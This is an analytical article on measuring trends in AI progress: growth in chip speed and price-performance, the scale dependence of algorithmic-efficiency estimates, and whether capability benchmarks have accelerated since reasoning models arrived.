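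The series jumps when a new number format enters because the new chip does easier arithmetic than the old one. Going from 16 bits to 4 raises speed about fourfold, and sparsity doubles it again. Without this eightfold gain, speed grew about 130-fold, or 84% a year. The jump resembles a moving mix in which the whole series crosses the level gap at once, and each halving of the bits adds 0.3 orders of magnitude to that gap.

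Growth from shorter numbers has a limit, just as a group's share can't exceed 100%. A 4-bit format can be halved only twice before it reaches a single bit. If each halving doubled the speed, chips would become at most four times faster this way.

One remedy is to multiply speed by the number of bits. US export rules use this product, called Total Processing Performance, to compare chips. A chip that runs twice as fast with half the bits gets the same score in both formats, so a new format normally causes no jump. The B300 is one exception. It performs 4,500 trillion operations a second with 8 bits and 14,000 trillion with 4, so the new format raises its score from 36,000 to 56,000. Only buyers whose models work well with 4-bit numbers get that gain.

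### The best chip of each year

Restricting the NVIDIA data to the best chip of each year raises some growth rates and lowers others. Del Sozzo and colleagues picked 18 such chips by their average speed across the three formats. The table compares these chips with the full set. The two per-dollar rates for the best chips come from dividing growth in speed by growth in price.

| Growth a year | All chips | Best of each year |
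|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62% | 69% |
| 32-bit speed | 51% | 58% |
| Release price | 15% | 23% |
| Rated power | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | 41% | about 38% |
| 32-bit speed per dollar | 31% | about 29% |

The best chips gained speed faster than the rest of the range, but their prices rose so much faster that their speed per dollar improved more slowly. Whether the leading chips appear to progress faster or slower than average therefore depends on which measure an analyst plots. The per-dollar rates are less certain because prices are available for only 68 of the 102 chips, and NVIDIA rarely publishes them for its most advanced products.

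Across all chips, 32-bit speed per dollar grew 0.118 orders of magnitude a year, almost the same as the 0.122 that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found for a much more varied set of chips. The two studies cover different chips and years, so the agreement may be a coincidence. Still, it suggests that much of the faster growth in raw speed came from NVIDIA selling more expensive chips.

Some NVIDIA data-centre chips use GDDR, the memory found in ordinary graphics cards. Since 2016 others have used high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which moves data much faster but costs more. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data moved per second, grew about 13% a year for GDDR chips and 27% for HBM chips. The pooled rate of 23% lies between them, as in the mildest kind of composition effect. The memory data also include a case in which the pooled slope lies outside the range of the group slopes.

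Del Sozzo and colleagues found that bandwidth per dollar grew 4.6% a year for GDDR chips and slightly faster for HBM chips, but 7.8% a year for the two groups combined, which is faster than either alone. HBM chips came later and offered about twice as much bandwidth per dollar on average, so including them made the combined trend steeper. Memory capacity per dollar grew 11.4% a year for GDDR chips but only 9.0% for the two groups combined, which is slower than either alone. Early HBM chips held less memory than the largest GDDR chips and cost more, so including them made the combined trend flatter. The trend lines fit loosely, and time explains only 17% and 29% of the variation in bandwidth per dollar within the two groups, so these small differences could be chance.

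### Weighting chips by spending

All the lines so far count each chip model once, however many units the maker sold. Epoch AI also publishes a series that weights chips by purchases. For each quarter it divides the combined performance of the AI chips sold by the money spent on them:

performance per dollar = Σ(performance × units) ÷ Σ(price × units)

The sums cover 24 chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, and performance is speed multiplied by bits. From early 2023 to late 2025, the result grew 49% a year after inflation (90% interval 36% to 66%). That is 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years.

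This average can behave very differently from an average over chip models. In the last quarter of 2025, the best-value chip in the data was Google's TPU v6e, with 5.9 times the performance per dollar of NVIDIA's H100, but it accounted for under 3% of spending, while more than half went to NVIDIA's GB300, which offered 2.3 times the H100's value. For the chips that Epoch AI lists by name, the simple average over models on sale rose only from 2.8 to 3.1 times the H100's value between the third quarter of 2024 and the end of 2025, while the spending-weighted average rose from 0.9 to 2.3 times. Some very good-value chips were already on sale in 2024, but buyers had not yet shifted most of their spending to NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300.

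A chip's specification doesn't improve after launch, so a given model offers better value only if its price falls relative to other prices. The H100 rose from 0.80 to 1.00 on Epoch AI's scale in three years, through modest price cuts and inflation. The average for all 24 chips rose from 1.0 to 2.3 by the end of 2025, but it would have reached about 1.2 if buyers had kept dividing their spending among the chips as they did in the third quarter of 2024.

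Most of this growth therefore comes from a changing mix of chips. When each chip model is its own group, a new invention can raise the average only by drawing spending away from older models, so the composition effect is the real progress that the analyst wants to measure. It is misleading only if someone mistakes it for an improvement within a group, such as a fall in the price of existing chips.

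The 49% rate also averages two very different periods. Value rose about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell chips took over. Part of the earlier slow growth was due to the H20, a weaker chip that NVIDIA sold in China to comply with US export rules. It offered about a third of the H100's value and made up a tenth of spending in the second quarter of 2024. Without it, the average for that quarter would have been 1.05 instead of 0.98. Extending the 49% rate assumes that buyers will soon move to another generation with a similar advantage.

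Epoch AI also mixes two kinds of price, using market prices for NVIDIA's chips but procurement costs for Google's and Amazon's, because those two companies mostly used their chips themselves or rented them out. A shift in spending towards Google's chips would raise the average value per dollar even if outside buyers got no better value than before.

### More chips or more powerful ones

Shipment data can separate growth in the number of chips from growth in the computing capacity of each. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (2026), Venkat Somala and Josh You estimate that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 65% more than in the second. The total computing capacity of these shipments doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's unit for comparing chips by their maximum 8-bit speed.

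The average compute per TPU shipped rose about 21% in a quarter (2 ÷ 1.65 = 1.21), from 2.1 to 2.5 H100-equivalents. This average can rise without any TPU model improving, and Somala and You attribute the increase to a shift to more powerful chips. The new TPU 8i may have contributed, since Broadcom began production shipments of it in its quarter ending in early August, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

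A rise of 21% a quarter would more than double the computing power of the average chip each year, but a shift between models can't continue once the newest one makes up all the shipments. The 21% is also approximate, since the gain per chip would be 15% if capacity grew by a factor of 1.9 rather than 2, and 27% if it grew by a factor of 2.1. Epoch AI has no unit counts from Broadcom, so it estimates them from a model of chip costs and the company's profit margin. An error in the assumed cost of a TPU would therefore change both the estimated number of chips and the estimated mix of models.

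### Matching the series to the question

These rates measure different things, and most of them can be right at once.

| Question | Suitable series | Growth found |
|---|---|---|
| What can engineers build? | Speed of the best chip of each year, in one number format | 69% a year (NVIDIA, 16-bit) |
| What can a buyer get for a dollar? | Speed per dollar of the chips on offer, in one number format | 41% a year (NVIDIA, 16-bit) |
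| What did buyers get on average? | Performance per dollar weighted by spending | 49% a year (2023 to 2025) |
| What can the installed stock deliver? | Total capacity of the chips sold so far, for a stated kind of work | 2.6-fold or 4.6-fold (year to mid-2026) |

The spending-weighted series is the closest match for estimating what AI developers as a whole pay for computing, but it begins only in 2023. A single developer's costs can follow a different trend if it uses its own chips, as Google does. The best-chip series suits questions about technical limits, but the 69% includes the one-off gain from 16-bit circuits and tensor cores.

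The computing capacity of the installed stock grows much faster than any measure of chip quality because the number of chips is also growing. Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. But the rate depends on the work the chips are meant to do. Epoch AI's *Publications* page lists a November 2026 estimate that the stock's capacity for agentic inference (running AI models on long tasks with many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold.

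Blackwell chips made up 50% of the stock's peak speed by mid-2026 but 73% of its capacity for agentic inference, the technology site iXBT reported in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). They had 2.7 times as much inference capacity per unit of peak speed as the other chips because they had better memory and faster links between chips. Blackwell's lead is therefore larger in inference capacity than in peak speed, so the same shift towards Blackwell produces faster measured growth in inference capacity.

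The inference figures come from a model of how chips handle a standard task, and in a test with the AI model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted rate. Epoch AI expects growth in inference capacity to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, while the whole stock grew 4.6-fold. The stock can't keep growing faster than the additions to it. In Epoch AI's model, moving from NVIDIA's H200 to the GB300 raised inference capacity per chip eightfold, but the next step, to the VR200, should raise it only about 2.2-fold.

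## Algorithmic efficiency: one rate for small and large models

Better algorithms and training data reduce the training compute needed to reach a fixed performance. Researchers measure this reduction over time as algorithmic efficiency, separately from improvements in chips, which give a developer more computation per dollar. If a 2025 model matches a 2023 model with a quarter of the compute, efficiency has doubled each year. The best-known estimate gives one rate for models of every size. Later experiments suggest that large models gained far more efficiency than small ones, so part of the measured rate may come from models getting larger.

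The measured rate of progress depends on the performance level the analyst chooses as a target. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown re-implemented 15 image classifiers and found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute than in 2012, a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that an easier target makes progress look slower and a harder one makes it look faster. Early designs could reach an easy target with a little more compute than later ones, but might have needed almost unlimited compute to reach a hard one.

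### A single halving time

A regression doesn't require choosing a target performance level, because it uses models at every level. For *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 400 language models tested on three standard collections of English text. About 231 of them had a known test result, publication date, number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and amount of training text. These models were published from 2012 to 2023 and span more than eight orders of magnitude of compute. The main analysis used at most three models from any one paper, which removed about 50 of these.

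The regression starts from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss (its average error in predicting the next piece of text) from its size and training data:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. E is the loss that no model could avoid, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues represented progress by replacing N and D with "effective" values that grow by a constant percentage each year. A 2020 model then behaves like a larger 2015 model trained on more text. The preferred version sets E to zero and lets A and B differ between the text collections, but every model has the same exponents and the same yearly progress.

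On this estimate, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), an efficiency gain of 2.7x, or 0.43 OOM, a year. The ten versions of the equation that best predicted held-out models gave a median of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies a 22,000-fold gain, although the researchers did not directly observe even a 10,000-fold gain in their data.

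The equation assumes that a model trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP gains as much from a year of progress as one trained with 10²⁴. Ho and colleagues gave this as a reason for caution, writing that recent inventions might do little for much smaller models and that they had no compelling evidence that anyone could train extremely small models to match much larger ones. They also tried versions with other kinds of scaling exponents, including exponents that change over time, and these predicted held-out results almost as well as the preferred version. The data therefore don't determine whether efficiency rose equally at all sizes. Later models are also usually larger, which makes the effects of date and size hard to separate.

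### How growth in size can look like invention

Suppose someone invents a training method whose advantage grows with compute. A model trained this way with compute C matches an old-method model trained with (C ÷ 10¹⁵)^0.2 times as much. The two methods perform equally at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but matching the new one would take the old one 10 times as much compute at 10²⁰ FLOP and 100 times as much at 10²⁵. Every developer adopts the new method at once, and nobody invents anything else. The typical model's training compute starts at 10²⁰ FLOP and grows by 0.65 orders of magnitude a year.

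| Year | Compute of typical model (FLOP) | Its efficiency against the old method | Efficiency of a model kept at 10¹⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | 10x | 4x |
| 5 | 1.8 × 10²³ | 45x | 4x |
| 10 | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 200x | 4x |

Efficiency is 0.2 OOM higher for each additional OOM of compute, and the mix of model sizes moves up by 0.65 OOM a year. A line fitted to the typical models therefore rises by 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.13 OOM a year, or about 1.35x, even with no further invention. The rise comes entirely from the changing mix, since the slope is zero at any fixed size. Developers who keep scaling up do get the extra efficiency, but it stops rising when their compute stops growing.

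Researchers call such an invention scale-dependent. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses a steeper example, an algorithm whose efficiency gain is 2x at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 1,000x at about 10²⁵ FLOP. This corresponds to a gain that grows as compute to the power of 0.27.

A regression that includes model size can handle this if all its models use the same method, because the fitted exponents absorb the effect. The problem arises when old and new methods have to share one set of exponents. Small early models then follow a flatter curve than large later ones, and the term for yearly progress can absorb part of the difference. The bias depends on the data and need not be 0.13 OOM.

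### Experiments on small networks

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained old and new designs to find out where the 22,000-fold gain came from. They started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. The largest gain, 1.87x, came from moving the normalization step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range. A better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, gave 1.67x. A newer way of encoding word positions gave 1.44x, and a newer activation function gave 1.17x.

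Multiplying these gains overstates the total. Reverting four components together to imitate an early Transformer multiplied the compute needed by only 1.33, although the product of their separate effects is 3.55. The LSTM, a common design for language models before the Transformer, needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer, compared with a predicted 21.7 times. Other studies suggest further gains of up to 3x from better data, about 1.6x from better ways of splitting text into pieces, and 2x from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network at a time. Including all of these, the total gain at small scale is only 76x.

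The researchers then trained each design at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for Transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. The reducible part of the loss scaled as compute to the power −0.093 for modern Transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs, so the gap between them widens with scale. To match the loss that the Transformer reached with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. To match the lower loss that the Transformer reached with about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, it needed 29 times as much. The fitted exponents imply that the Transformer's advantage grows as compute to the power 0.3 or 0.4, faster than in the example above. The early-style Transformer's exponent was −0.089, close to the modern one's, which suggests that the refinements since 2017 help about equally at every size tested.

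Gundlach and colleagues identified one other scale-dependent change, in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. Researchers at OpenAI recommended in 2020 that most extra compute go into larger models. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. The older rule wastes more compute at larger scale, and Gundlach and colleagues calculated that correcting it had improved efficiency 3.7x by 2023. This figure assumes that developers had followed the older rule, which is unclear for many models.

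Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the paper's figure for the training compute of notable models in 2023, the efficiency gain from replacing LSTMs with Transformers is 352x. The Chinchilla correction multiplies this by 3.7 and all other measured changes multiply it by another 2.6, for a total of about 3,360x since 2012, or 2.1x a year. The first two changes, whose effects depend on scale, account for 88% of the total gain in log terms. For a model trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20x, or about 1.3x a year. That total is less than the 32x that Moore's law would give in a decade.

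Ho and colleagues' pooled regression put the Transformer's advantage at 6.6x for 10²² FLOP and 7.2x for 10²⁵, almost the same at both sizes. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate is much larger, at 77x for the compute levels of 2017 alone. The pooled regression used the same exponents for Transformers and older designs, so it could capture little of any advantage that grows with scale.

Measured progress also depends on which older method an analyst uses as the baseline. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers gains about 63% in efficiency a year when compared with LSTMs, but shows no growth when compared with ordinary Transformers, because Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain over ordinary Transformers as a constant 2x.

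The extrapolation is the weak point, because the largest experiments used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, five orders of magnitude less than the 2023 models. The LSTM curve must be extrapolated even further, since an LSTM would need more than 10²⁵ FLOP to match one of those models. If the curves keep their measured values at 10¹⁶ FLOP but the difference between their exponents changes by 25% either way, the total gain ranges from 485x to 35,860x, which includes the pooled figure of 22,000x. The scale-dependent changes remain the larger part of the gain in these tests, so their importance is better supported than the size of the total gain.

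Other evidence also points towards scale dependence. Jack Sanderson and colleagues reviewed the literature and ran small tests, and they report in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Even small refinements may gain more at scale. A commenter on *We run out of data in 2028-2031* noted that such refinements gave Gundlach's tiny Transformer a gain of about 3x, while a public project called nanoGPT got about 10x from basically the same changes to the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. This is only a hint, because the two projects did not run a matched comparison.

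### Estimates from 2x to 60x a year

Newer estimates from existing models are mostly higher than the pooled 2.7x. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined results from 38 tests into one capability score for each of 179 models. They used twelve models from three generations of Meta's Llama family to estimate how much the score rises with compute when the training recipe stays the same. They credited algorithms with any improvement that compute did not account for.

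This gave a central estimate of 6x a year among the most capable models of each date. Choosing Llama 2 gives an estimate of 4x, while choosing Llama 3.1 gives 20x. Following the models with the best algorithms for their date, instead of the most capable ones, raises the central estimate to 9x. The researchers excluded models they knew were distilled, meaning trained on the output of a larger model.

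Like the 2024 regression, this method assumes that compute requirements fall at the same rate for models of every size. Ho, Denain and colleagues acknowledged that requirements might fall faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, but they had too little data to test this. If newer recipes gain more from each extra unit of compute, the researchers would have counted the growth in frontier models' size as algorithmic progress.

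The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. In its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher estimated how fast the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. He used models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on a capability index from the company Artificial Analysis. For each of several scores, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median of these rates was 16x a year, and an average with weights he chose himself was 57x.

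The rates for individual scores run from 2.1x to about 30,000x. The highest comes from a series that starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with much lower estimated compute, reached the same score about a week later, too soon for better algorithms to explain the difference. Without this one score, the weighted average falls from 57x to 25x. The full post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, also compares two Alibaba models in a way that is less exposed to this problem. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the compute, a rate of roughly 40x a year. But this is a single pair, and Scher chose it partly because both models were near the frontier of efficiency.

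| Method | Models compared | Growth in efficiency a year |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled regression | Language models of all sizes, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7x (1.8x to 6.4x) |
| Scaling experiments | Small networks, extended to notable models of 2023 | 2.1x |
| Scaling experiments | Small networks at a fixed 10¹⁶ FLOP | 1.3x |
| Capability scores | Most capable models of each date, without distilled ones | 6x (1x to 50x) |
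| Capability scores | Models with the best algorithms of each date, without distilled ones | 9x (3x to 40x) |
| Catch-up | Lowest-compute models to reach each score, 2023 to 2025 | 16x to 57x |

Model size explains the difference between the two rows for scaling experiments and may explain part of the 6x. It can't explain the high catch-up rate. The later models in a catch-up series use less compute than the earlier ones, so a scale-dependent invention would help them less and lower the measured rate.

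How developers trained the models explains more. Catch-up models may learn from the output of larger ones, and many recent models use extra compute when they answer, which the training figures exclude. The pooled regression covers only pre-training, the main stage of learning from text. A commenter on the MIRI post added that later models may score well partly because developers optimized them for the tests.

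The same commenter objected to the single average because some early models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had used large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. He wanted one rate for catching up with those models and another for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini, since a combined rate described neither case. He also claimed that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 drove the result, but withdrew this when Scher left them out and still got a median of 16x and an average of 44x. Their forecasts for the following year were close, with Scher predicting a 20-fold fall in compute and the commenter about 13-fold.

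Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three estimates that imply halving times of about 8, 6 and 7½ months. One is the pooled regression, one is a guess by Dario Amodei, and one is calculated from the falling price of using open models. The price of running a model and the compute needed to train it can fall at different rates.

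### A reply from the pooled estimates' lead author

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, a lead author of both the 2024 regression and the 2025 capability study, accepted much of the criticism. He wrote that almost all existing estimates were misleading because they credited new algorithms with gains that came from better data or from scaling up a few inventions. If efficiency had improved 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which appeared almost six years earlier, but the two designs are not very different.

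He also reported Parker Whitfill's objection to the 2024 regression, which treats all laboratories as equally good at any one date, although some have better algorithms and data than others. Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. A recalculation with updated data left the central estimate at about 3x a year but widened the 95% interval to between 1.5x and 64x.

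Ho was not fully convinced by the scaling experiments. He was discussing the first version of the paper, in which the extrapolated gain exceeded 20,000x at 10²³ FLOP, but his main doubts also apply to the revision. The experiments are small, and how gains depend on scale might change at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on data or post-training. Ho's best guess was 10x a year including post-training, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x.

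He thought better data explained recent progress more convincingly than scale-dependent inventions did, since capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If scale-dependent inventions produce most of the gains, efficiency growth should slow when developers stop increasing their compute, but if better data produces most of them, efficiency growth could continue, unless the benefit of better data also depends on scale.

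## AI capability scores: reasoning models and the question of acceleration

Some of the efficiency estimates rely on capability scores, which also measure progress directly. Several such measures have risen faster since 2024. The speed-up came at about the time OpenAI released the first two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Developers train reasoning models to produce long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Progress may have accelerated and may continue to accelerate, or a faster-improving kind of model may have taken the lead, which can happen only once. Both explanations fit the faster rise in scores, but they lead to different forecasts.

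### What the scores measure

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the scoring method of Ho and colleagues to 41 benchmarks, or standard tests. Few models have taken every test, so Epoch AI works out how hard each test is from the models that have taken several. A model scores higher if it does well on harder tests. Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. The scale has no maximum. Ho and colleagues point out that the underlying statistical model contains no information about dates or compute, so it does not build a trend into the scores.

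METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. In METR's 2025 data, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4 to 137 minutes for GPT-5. Analysts plot the logarithm of the horizon.

Epoch AI built a third measure from several sets of mathematics problems. It assumes that

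chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. The percentage of correct answers must flatten as it nears 100%, but ability can keep rising in a straight line, which makes it more suitable for a trend.

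### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to these three measures and to a fourth, an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual tasks.

| Curve | Rate of progress it implies |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Constant within each group, with a possible jump between them |
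| Line with at most one bend | Constant after the bend |
| Log-augmented line | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Keeps rising as a power of time |
| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

To compare the curves, the researchers fitted each one to early models only and measured its error in predicting later ones. They added the next model and repeated the process. The first fits used models up to June 2024 for the ECI and up to January 2024 for time horizons. Before looking at the results, the researchers chose error over the next six months as their main measure.

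They also prepared the data in four ways. One kept only models that set a record, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily series, one of them by drawing straight lines between successive records so that frequent releases would not be mistaken for faster progress. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

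The researchers found strong evidence that progress on the ECI, time horizons and the mathematics index had sped up, compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. Across the three measures, fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump in performance and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others.

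WeirdML scores showed no speed-up, and a single straight line fitted them best. The researchers suggested that developers had not trained their models for its conditions, which allow only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. But they had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a bend reliably.

The three measures that sped up are less independent than they look. All of them emphasize programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically, and developers have concentrated on training models for such tasks. The study therefore gives good evidence of a speed-up in these fields but little about work that is harder to check.

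The study tests steady growth against several kinds of acceleration, but none of its eight curves can level off gradually, so it can't rule out an S-curve whose steepest part falls in these years.

### How a new leader can look like acceleration

Epoch AI updated the split with ECI data from 1 September 2026. It found that, among models that set a record for their group, scores rose 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 points a year for the others. The two fitted lines are 4.7 points apart on 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. That gap equals about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

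If these rates hold exactly and reasoning models enter 5 points ahead, the best score gains 6 points a year until September 2024, jumps by 5 points, and then gains 14 points a year. In a second case, only one kind of model exists, and its yearly gain grows by 4 points every year.

| Year to mid-September | Gain if a new group takes the lead | Gain if progress keeps accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6 | 6 |
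| 2024 | 11 | 10 |
| 2025 | 14 | 14 |
| 2026 | 14 | 18 |
| 2027 | 14 | 22 |
| 2028 | 14 | 26 |

Up to 2025 the columns differ by one point, which is less than the uncertainty in most scores. Over the next three years the best score rises by 42 points in the first column and 66 in the second. This 24-point difference is larger than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

In the first case, the 5 points are the level gap, and the new group's share of the lead jumps from zero to 100%, so the trend bends once and the rate stays constant afterwards. More frequent readings would help distinguish the cases. Measured from mid-March to mid-March, the first case gives gains of 6, 15 and 14, which looks like a step rather than a steady climb.

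This split identifies reasoning models by how developers trained them, whereas the 2022 division of training compute sorted models by the plotted variable. But the researchers chose this split in 2026, when they already knew that progress had sped up. Fitting each curve only to earlier scores doesn't remove the benefit of hindsight.

### A bend before the first reasoning model

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI did not separate the models into groups. It fitted two connected straight lines to the record ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025. In the best fit, the bend fell on 8 April 2024, and growth rose from 8.3 points a year before it to 15.5 after, a 1.85-fold increase (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1). The two-line fit had a better Bayesian information criterion than a single line in about 80% of 2,000 resamples of the data. Epoch AI did not test it against a smooth curve and has noted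 elsewhere that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single break.

The bend comes five months before o1-preview, and even the late end of its 90% interval, 19 August 2024, is a few weeks before that release. The requirement that the segments meet can explain this mismatch, which would otherwise look like evidence against the reasoning split. The two lines from the 2026 update, extended backwards, cross in early February 2024, because a gap of 4.7 points takes about seven months to close when the slopes differ by nearly 8 points a year. A continuous fit to a jump in September would therefore put the bend some months too early.

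A harder problem for the split is that non-reasoning models did not improve at a steady rate. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the next record, set by Claude 3 Opus almost a year later, was only 126.5. Over the following twelve months, the non-reasoning record rose by 11 points, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5. The slope of 6 points a year averages these two very different periods.

The slope for the ten non-reasoning models also depends heavily on GPT-4, which is by far the earliest of them. Without GPT-4, the slope is 10.8 points a year, and reasoning models would have improved only about 1.3 times as fast as the others, instead of more than twice as fast. GPT-4's score is also uncertain (90% interval: 120.8 to 130.1). If its true value were near the bottom of that range, the slope for all ten models would rise to almost 9 points a year.

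One reason to keep GPT-4 in the fit is that the slow growth in the two years up to Claude 3 Opus seems real. The earlier analysis put GPT-3.5, from March 2022, at 118.6, so the record rose by only about 8 points in that time. The speed-up appears to have begun in early 2024 among models that did not yet reason at length, so the change to reasoning models in September can't explain its start. GPT-4 may also have been so far ahead that the record stood still while other developers caught up, then rose quickly once they had. AlphaGo Zero may have had a similar effect on records for training compute.

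Time horizons don't show a clean jump either. In the METR data that Epoch AI used for the earlier analysis, o1-preview had a horizon of 22 minutes. A month later, a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, reached 30 minutes. The record doubled about every eight months from GPT-4 to that version of Sonnet, then about every four months up to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The later rate is uncertain because the interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon runs from under two hours to over twenty.

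### What the label covers

Epoch AI acknowledged that "reasoning" is not a clean category. Within a few months, developers began using more compute when models answer, relying more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after the main training stage, and having models write out their reasoning. These changes affected overlapping but not identical sets of models. The data can show that progress was faster after these changes, but not which change was responsible.

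Pairs of related models offer a partial check, because the models in each pair share roughly the same underlying network. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on V3. V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024, and R1 scored 139.7 a month later. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B on the same day. The "Thinking" version, which reasons before it answers, scored 144.8, and the "Instruct" version scored 139.0. The gaps of 6.6 and 5.8 points are close to the jump between the fitted lines, so the jump is the best-supported part of the split.

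These pairs give less support to the difference in slope. If it had lasted, the two lines would have been about 11 points apart by July 2025, nearly twice the gap between the Qwen models. One pair from one company is weak evidence, especially since each score is uncertain by a few points. But the small gap would make sense if the newer training methods had also improved models that answer directly, for example because developers trained those models on the output of reasoning models. The slopes would then reflect a change in how developers train models in general.

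Epoch AI's labels can't settle this. For simplicity, the September update counts every model released after GPT-4.5 (27 February 2025) as a reasoning model, including the Instruct version of Qwen3, so after that date the label reflects only when a model came out. This has little effect on the upper line, because the models that have set records since then do reason at length. But the lower line ends in February 2025, so it can't show any later speed-up among non-reasoning models.

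The split has the best overall record, but not by enough to exclude the forecasts in the right-hand column of the illustration. The researchers tested how stable the ranking of the curves was by leaving out one model, or a tenth of a daily series, at a time. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials stayed on the list of best fits. For each individual measure, several of the curves that keep steepening performed well, so the researchers could not give a precise growth rate.

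### When every leading model is a reasoning model

Reasoning models have set every overall ECI record since o1-mini, so the switch to reasoning models is complete and can't bend the trend line again. Separating reasoning from non-reasoning models is still useful for choosing a starting date, because a line fitted to all records since 2023 would include the jump and the slower years before it. The separation can't show whether the rate will now stay constant, which depends on the trend among reasoning models alone.

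So far that trend is close to straight. All 13 records from September 2024 to June 2026 lie within about 2 points of the fitted line. There is only weak evidence of further acceleration. A line through the first seven records rises 12.7 points a year and a line through the last seven rises 18.3, but fitting a quadratic curve to all 13 instead of a straight line reduces the squared error by only about a tenth, and chance could easily produce that much improvement.

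The two records set after the April report allow a small test of two forecasts. One is a straight line fitted to the records set by reasoning models up to March 2026. The other is a quadratic curve fitted to all the records since GPT-4, which assumes that acceleration continues.

| New record | ECI score | Straight line for reasoning models | Quadratic curve for all records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.4 | 162.5 |
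| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 162.5 | 161.1 | 165.3 |

The curve's forecast was closer to the April result, and the line's was closer to the June result. Two results over such a short period can't show which forecast is better. By mid-November, newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were at the top of the index, according to Epoch AI. The forecasts diverge quickly, with the curve reaching about 221 by June 2028 while the line would still be below 190, so another year or two of records should be far more informative than the data so far.

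The April finding therefore still holds in the 2026 data. The faster growth rate, 14 points a year, is about 2.2 times the slower rate of 6, within the range of two to three that the researchers had reported. The two analyses share most of their models, so this is only weak confirmation, and the slower rate still depends on GPT-4.

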